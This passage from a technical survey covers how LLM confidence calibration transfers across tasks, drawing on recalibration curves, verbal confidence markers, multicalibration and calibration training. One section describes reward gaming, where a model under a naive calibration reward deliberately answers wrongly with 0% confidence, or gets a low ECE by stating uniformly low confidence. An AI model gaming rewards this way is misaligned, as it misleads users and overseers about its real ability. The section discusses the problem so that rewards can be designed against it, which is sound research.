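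For some tasks, a program can generate both the question and the correct answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) used such tasks, including matrix multiplication, to check every number in long answers. Across more than 50 models, reasoning improved accuracy but made confidence worse at separating right parts of an answer from wrong ones. Faulty keys can't explain that result, which supports the similar pattern in GPT-3.5's answers on GSM8K. Programs can generate keys for arithmetic and symbolic tasks, but people still have to write and check the keys for law and ethics benchmarks.

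## Whether a correction learned on one kind of task holds on another

Programs can check arithmetic answers automatically, but checking legal answers takes an expert's time. Developers would save a lot of work if they could correct a model's confidence using arithmetic questions and then apply the same correction to law. A test that mixes the two can make reusing the correction look safer than it is, because overconfidence on one task can cancel out underconfidence on the other.

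Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question in mathematics and law, and gets all the mathematics questions and 80% of the law questions right. On a test with equal numbers of each, accuracy is 90% and ECE is zero, but the model is underconfident by 10 percentage points on mathematics and overconfident by 10 on law. A correction based on the mixed test would change nothing, so the model would still make twice as many errors on law as its stated confidence implies.

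### Fitting a curve to known answers

Recalibration adjusts confidence scores after the fact, using questions whose answers are known. The usual method is to fit a curve that converts each original score $s$ into a corrected one. Two common curves start from the log-odds of the score, $\text{logit}(s)=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which is zero at 50%. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number $T$. Platt scaling multiplies them by $a$ and adds $b$. The function $\sigma$ then turns the result back into a probability:

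$$g_T(s)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right),\qquad g_{a,b}(s)=\sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(s)+b\bigr)$$

Suppose a model has 90% confidence in every answer, but its accuracy is 98% on arithmetic and 70% on law. Fitting the temperature on law gives $T=2.6$, which lowers the model's confidence to 70%. On arithmetic, this increases underconfidence from 8 to 28 percentage points. Fitting on arithmetic gives $T=0.56$, which raises confidence to 98% and increases overconfidence on law from 20 to 28 percentage points, and neither correction changes AUROC.

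*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested how often such curves fail on a new task. It used language models as judges, which read another model's answer and state the probability that it is correct. In the main experiment, eight small judges scored 40 answers from each of eight tasks, including GSM8K, MMLU, StrategyQA, programming and summarization. The researchers fitted a curve on 24 answers from one task and tested it on 24 from another, for 448 combinations of judge and task pair. For comparison, they fitted curves on 16 answers from the new task.

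| Curve | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Combinations made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

The 34% and 9% that Afrin and Shihab contrast differ in both the type of curve and the source of the labels. With temperature scaling alone, using answers from the new task reduced the share made worse only from 13% to 9%, well within the margin of error. Platt scaling depended much more on having the right labels. A fifth of its fits produced an almost flat curve, which gave every answer on the new task nearly the same score regardless of the judge's output.

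The judges were also so overconfident that almost any reduction in confidence would have helped. Their average Brier score before correction was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got from always assigning 50%. Temperature scaling can move confidence toward 50% but never past it, which probably explains why it did relatively little harm. Even the best correction in the table lowered the average Brier score only to about 0.243.

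Stronger judges had less to gain from a correction fitted on another task. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 0.299 before correction, and Platt scaling fitted on another task made 55% of their combinations worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232 before correction. Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened its average score by 0.052, while fitting it on 16 answers from the new task improved the score by the same amount.

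The difference in accuracy between two tasks does little to predict these failures. In the main experiment, it had a correlation of only 0.25 with the change in Brier score, and the true correlation could be zero. When the judges scored answers from a different model, the correlation was 0.09. An example from the study's proofs shows why accuracy isn't enough. A judge scores half the answers 25% and the other half 75%. On one task, those scores match the share of right answers. On another, the answers scored 25% are right 75% of the time, and those scored 75% are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but the calibration error is 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

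No method can guarantee calibration on a new task without some known answers from it. For example, if a judge gives every answer the same score, the share of right answers could be 25% or 75%. Any single corrected score would be off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of those cases.

A better Brier score doesn't always lead to better decisions. When a user accepted every answer with a score of at least 50%, Platt curves fitted on the other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty for errors and rejected answers rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

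### What "probably" means on different datasets

People often judge confidence from words, and a researcher can recalibrate those words by measuring how often answers that use them are right. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) did this for seven models on seven datasets covering commonsense, arithmetic, law, medicine and general knowledge. On StrategyQA, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers and got 20 of them right, an accuracy of about 65%.

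When the researchers applied these values to new questions from the same dataset, calibration error averaged 0.082. On other datasets it averaged 0.177, slightly worse than the 0.166 for confidence that the models stated as a number. Words had some advantage within a dataset, because the researchers had fitted each word's value to known answers but used the models' numbers without adjustment.

When the model used a word such as "probably", it was more likely to be right on easy questions than on hard ones. The accuracy of answers given with a particular word varied mostly with the difficulty of the dataset, and its correlation with the model's overall accuracy on each dataset averaged 0.76. Converting each word to a fixed number would therefore produce the same hard-easy effect as a nearly constant stated confidence, with overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

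The words' ranking by reliability also changed between datasets. For example, answers marked "quite sure" could be more reliable than those marked "likely" on one dataset and less reliable on another. The rank correlation between datasets averaged 0.21 and was only 0.37 for Qwen2.5-32B, the most consistent model by this measure. More accurate models used the words more consistently, but seven models are a small sample.

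### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within each of a chosen set of groups, which can overlap. For every group $g$ and every confidence value $v$,

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid \text{confidence}=v,\ \text{group}=g)\approx v$$

In the opening example, a score multicalibrated for mathematics and law would be 100% on mathematics and 80% on law. A simple algorithm gets there one correction at a time. It looks for the combination of group and confidence value where a correction would help most, and replaces the confidence with the measured accuracy $u$. If the combination contains a share $m$ of all answers, this lowers the Brier score by

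$$m\,(v-u)^2$$

Here, each of the two corrections lowers it by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, from 0.09 to 0.08 in total.

The choice of groups matters because errors can also cancel within a topic. Fedorova and colleagues first multicalibrated Qwen3-8B's confidence by topic alone. Among computer-security answers with a corrected confidence of 70% to 80%, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so calibration looked almost perfect. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% when it had not, although mean confidence was about 76% in both cases.

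Their method, published in October 2026, therefore adds groups based on the reasoning text. A second language model reads each chain of thought and defines the groups by answering yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, takes back an earlier claim or checks a step independently. The table shows Brier scores on new questions from four benchmarks. PopQA, like TriviaQA, consists of factual questions.

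| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One correction for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from the single correction for all answers. Beyond that, reasoning groups helped more than topic groups on every benchmark except PopQA. Reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics, compared with the single correction, even though the algorithm didn't know each question's topic. This fits the finding that expressions of uncertainty went with the same kind of error in applied ethics and five other topics.

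A correction based on signs of doubt in the reasoning might transfer better than one made for a particular subject. Fedorova and colleagues report that corrections based on reasoning transferred well between four benchmarks, although each worked best on the benchmark that supplied its labels. But all four consist largely of knowledge questions, so transfer to arithmetic word problems or symbolic puzzles is less certain.

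### Training on one task and testing on others

Developers can also train a model to give better confidence estimates. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would know the answer. On other tasks, the predictions were partly useful but poorly calibrated.

*ConfTuner* is a newer method that trains the confidence a model writes out. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, start from the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to each whole number $i$ from 0 to 100 when it is about to state its confidence. With $y=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training penalty is

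$$\sum_{i=0}^{100}q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

This penalty is the expected Brier score of the number the model will write, so it is lowest on average when that number matches the true chance that the answer is right. Nobody therefore has to choose a target confidence for each answer during training.

The team trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Ministral with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. They then tested the models on four other datasets, including TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The table shows results averaged across the three models.

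| Dataset | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (trained) | 0.596 → 0.188 | 0.632 → 0.749 |
| TriviaQA | 0.331 → 0.189 | 0.578 → 0.729 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 → 0.272 | 0.583 → 0.652 |
| StrategyQA | 0.216 → 0.167 | 0.581 → 0.620 |
| GSM8K | 0.204 → 0.157 | 0.509 → 0.652 |

ECE fell by 43% on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, but by only 23% on StrategyQA and GSM8K. On GSM8K, failure prediction improved more than calibration did. Before training, the models' confidence separated right from wrong arithmetic answers no better than chance, and training on factual questions raised AUROC to 0.652. Qwen's AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.511 to 0.584, while its ECE stayed at 0.130. Training on one kind of question can therefore help a model rank its answers on another kind without improving its calibration.

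Some of the improvement also carried over to a different way of expressing confidence. When the trained Llama rated its confidence as high, medium or low instead of giving a number, its average AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the original model.

### Training on several tasks together

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 mini on a mixture of MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA. For each training question, they measured agreement among several answers and set the target confidence to the usual accuracy at that level of agreement. After training, the model could state this confidence in a single reply, without repeated sampling.

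On new questions from the three training datasets, ECE fell from 0.42–0.75 to 0.04–0.08. Accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement came from changes in the model's confidence. The initial ECE of 0.75 on GSM8K implies that the model got at most about a quarter of the problems right, so it probably had to answer without writing out its work.

The researchers also trained a version both to state its confidence in one answer and to choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right. They tested both versions on MetaMedQA and LegalBench, which neither had been trained on. MetaMedQA has medical questions, some of which have no correct diagnosis or treatment among the options, and LegalBench tests legal reasoning.

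| Unseen dataset | ECE: before, one skill, both | AUROC: before, one skill, both |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.10, 0.18, 0.13 | 0.67, 0.73, 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.23, 0.18, 0.15 | 0.71, 0.75, 0.79 |
| LegalBench | 0.33, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.58, 0.63, 0.66 |

The gains on LegalBench are encouraging because stated confidence has often been close to useless on legal questions, although the training data did include some medicine and law questions from MMLU-Pro. An AUROC of 0.66 would still leave many errors hard to find. On TruthfulQA, AUROC rose but calibration got worse, though the change in calibration was not statistically significant. The model was already fairly well calibrated there, so training that corrects severe overconfidence on other tasks may have overcorrected.

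When Steyvers and colleagues trained models only to compare questions, AUROC for stated confidence did not improve on any of the unseen datasets, and training only on stated confidence did little for comparisons. Training the comparison skill on a single dataset improved it little or not at all on the other two, and models trained on TriviaQA sometimes got worse on GSM8K.

### Rewarding calibrated answers

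Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model only for right answers, which gives it no incentive to express uncertainty. Developers can add a reward for calibrated confidence, but Tan, Lin and colleagues warn in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) that a badly designed reward can encourage wrong answers.

Suppose the reward is simply minus the squared difference between confidence and outcome. A model with a 60% chance of solving a problem can do no better than to try and state 60%, for an expected reward of −0.24. By giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0%, it can get a reward of zero. Adding one point for a right answer solves this. If the chance of success is $p$, an honest attempt with confidence $p$ then has an expected reward of

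$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This is 0.36 for the 60% problem and never less than the zero for a deliberate mistake.

Training before reinforcement learning also affects calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first trains a model on its reasoning and answers only where they are right, but on confidence for all its answers. Leaving out confidence on wrong answers weakened calibration because the model then saw fewer examples of low confidence.

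Rewards of this kind can affect calibration on tasks very different from the training task. After Qwen3-4B was trained on mathematics problems to express calibrated confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions was about the same as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Qwen3-4B answered far fewer of the questions correctly, so it could get a low ECE by giving every answer low confidence.

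### Reasoning tasks and retrieval tasks

*Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges the idea that one confidence scale works for all tasks. It divides benchmarks into two families, those that depend on reasoning and those that depend on retrieving or copying information. Training a model's confidence on some tasks in a family improved calibration on other tasks in that family, but made both calibration and accuracy worse on the other family.

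This happens because confidence means something different in each family. On a word problem, the uncertainty can be about whether the model's steps are right. When the answer is somewhere in a document, it can be about whether the model has found the right passage, even if copying the answer is trivial. Once the researchers separated these into reasoning uncertainty and evidence localization uncertainty, ordinary fine-tuning on example replies worked across both families again.

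There is good evidence that corrections transfer among reasoning tasks. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K to state how often it solved each problem in ten attempts. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.473 to 0.178 and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.63. Accuracy there also rose from 41% to 57%, which alone could explain about half of the improvement in ECE. On ARC-Challenge's science questions, ECE fell from 0.225 to 0.065 and AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.73. After training, the model also wrote longer replies and checked its work when its confidence was low, although nobody had trained it to do so.

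A control experiment suggests that a low ECE can be easy to learn. When Jang and colleagues replaced the confidence targets with random ones, training still reduced ECE on GSM8K from 0.21 to about 0.11, only 0.05 worse than with the real targets. The random targets contained no information about which problems the model could solve, so much of the improvement probably came from lower confidence overall.

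Several studies that tried to detect errors from a model's reasoning or internal activations also found that transfer depended on whether the tasks involved recall or calculation. Moran and Whiting trained a detector to predict errors from the way models reasoned about their confidence. Its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68 when trained on one mathematics benchmark and tested on another, but it did no better than chance between mathematics and factual recall. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), a detector trained on SimpleQA did better on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself. Transfer between reasoning tasks was less successful, and on MATH-500 a detector trained on that benchmark did better than one trained elsewhere. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics, but did find transfer between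 datasets that needed similar reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used the internal activations of two models to separate successful from failed reasoning on 25 tasks. A classifier trained on one task did better than chance on another in 587 of 600 pairs for both models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. Transfer to and from arithmetic was the weakest, at 0.55 to 0.63. Some signs of failure therefore seem to be shared across tasks, but they are weaker outside the type of task the classifier was trained on.

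Signs of failure may also carry over to other tasks better than signs of success. *Confidence over Time* (2026) studied how confidence rises and falls during a reply. Patterns associated with wrong answers on BIG-Bench Hard were more useful on other tasks than patterns associated with right answers, but patterns taken from those other tasks themselves worked better still.

Xuan and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that web search made software agents severely overconfident because the information they retrieved was unreliable, while tools that run code reduced overconfidence by giving definite feedback. Agents trained with a reward for calibration also did better on mathematics, but the researchers still recommend methods adapted to each domain.

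### One scale or several

ConfTuner seems to contradict *Confidence is Not Universal*, because training on HotpotQA improved both ECE and AUROC on GSM8K. But HotpotQA questions require both facts and several steps of reasoning, so the dataset may not belong clearly to either family. Steyvers and colleagues trained on both arithmetic and trivia, so their results don't show what happens when a model learns from one family alone, though their weak results with single datasets are more consistent with the division between families.

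The evidence favors training a model to use a single confidence scale on varied tasks rather than on one task. Even *Confidence is Not Universal* restores transfer within one model, by training it to distinguish two sources of doubt. A user can still read 80% confidence as an 80% chance of being right, whether the doubt concerns a calculation or a source.

Learning a confidence scale on some tasks doesn't guarantee the right level of confidence on every new one. Training improved the ranking of answers on TruthfulQA even as expected calibration error (ECE) rose, and the theoretical result about judges also applies to trained models. Someone who learns a correction on arithmetic should therefore test it on a sample of law questions before using it for law. In the judge experiment, sixteen answers were enough to improve a simple curve on average, but far too few to measure calibration precisely.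 This check is difficult for ethics questions because the sample needs an answer key that people accept.
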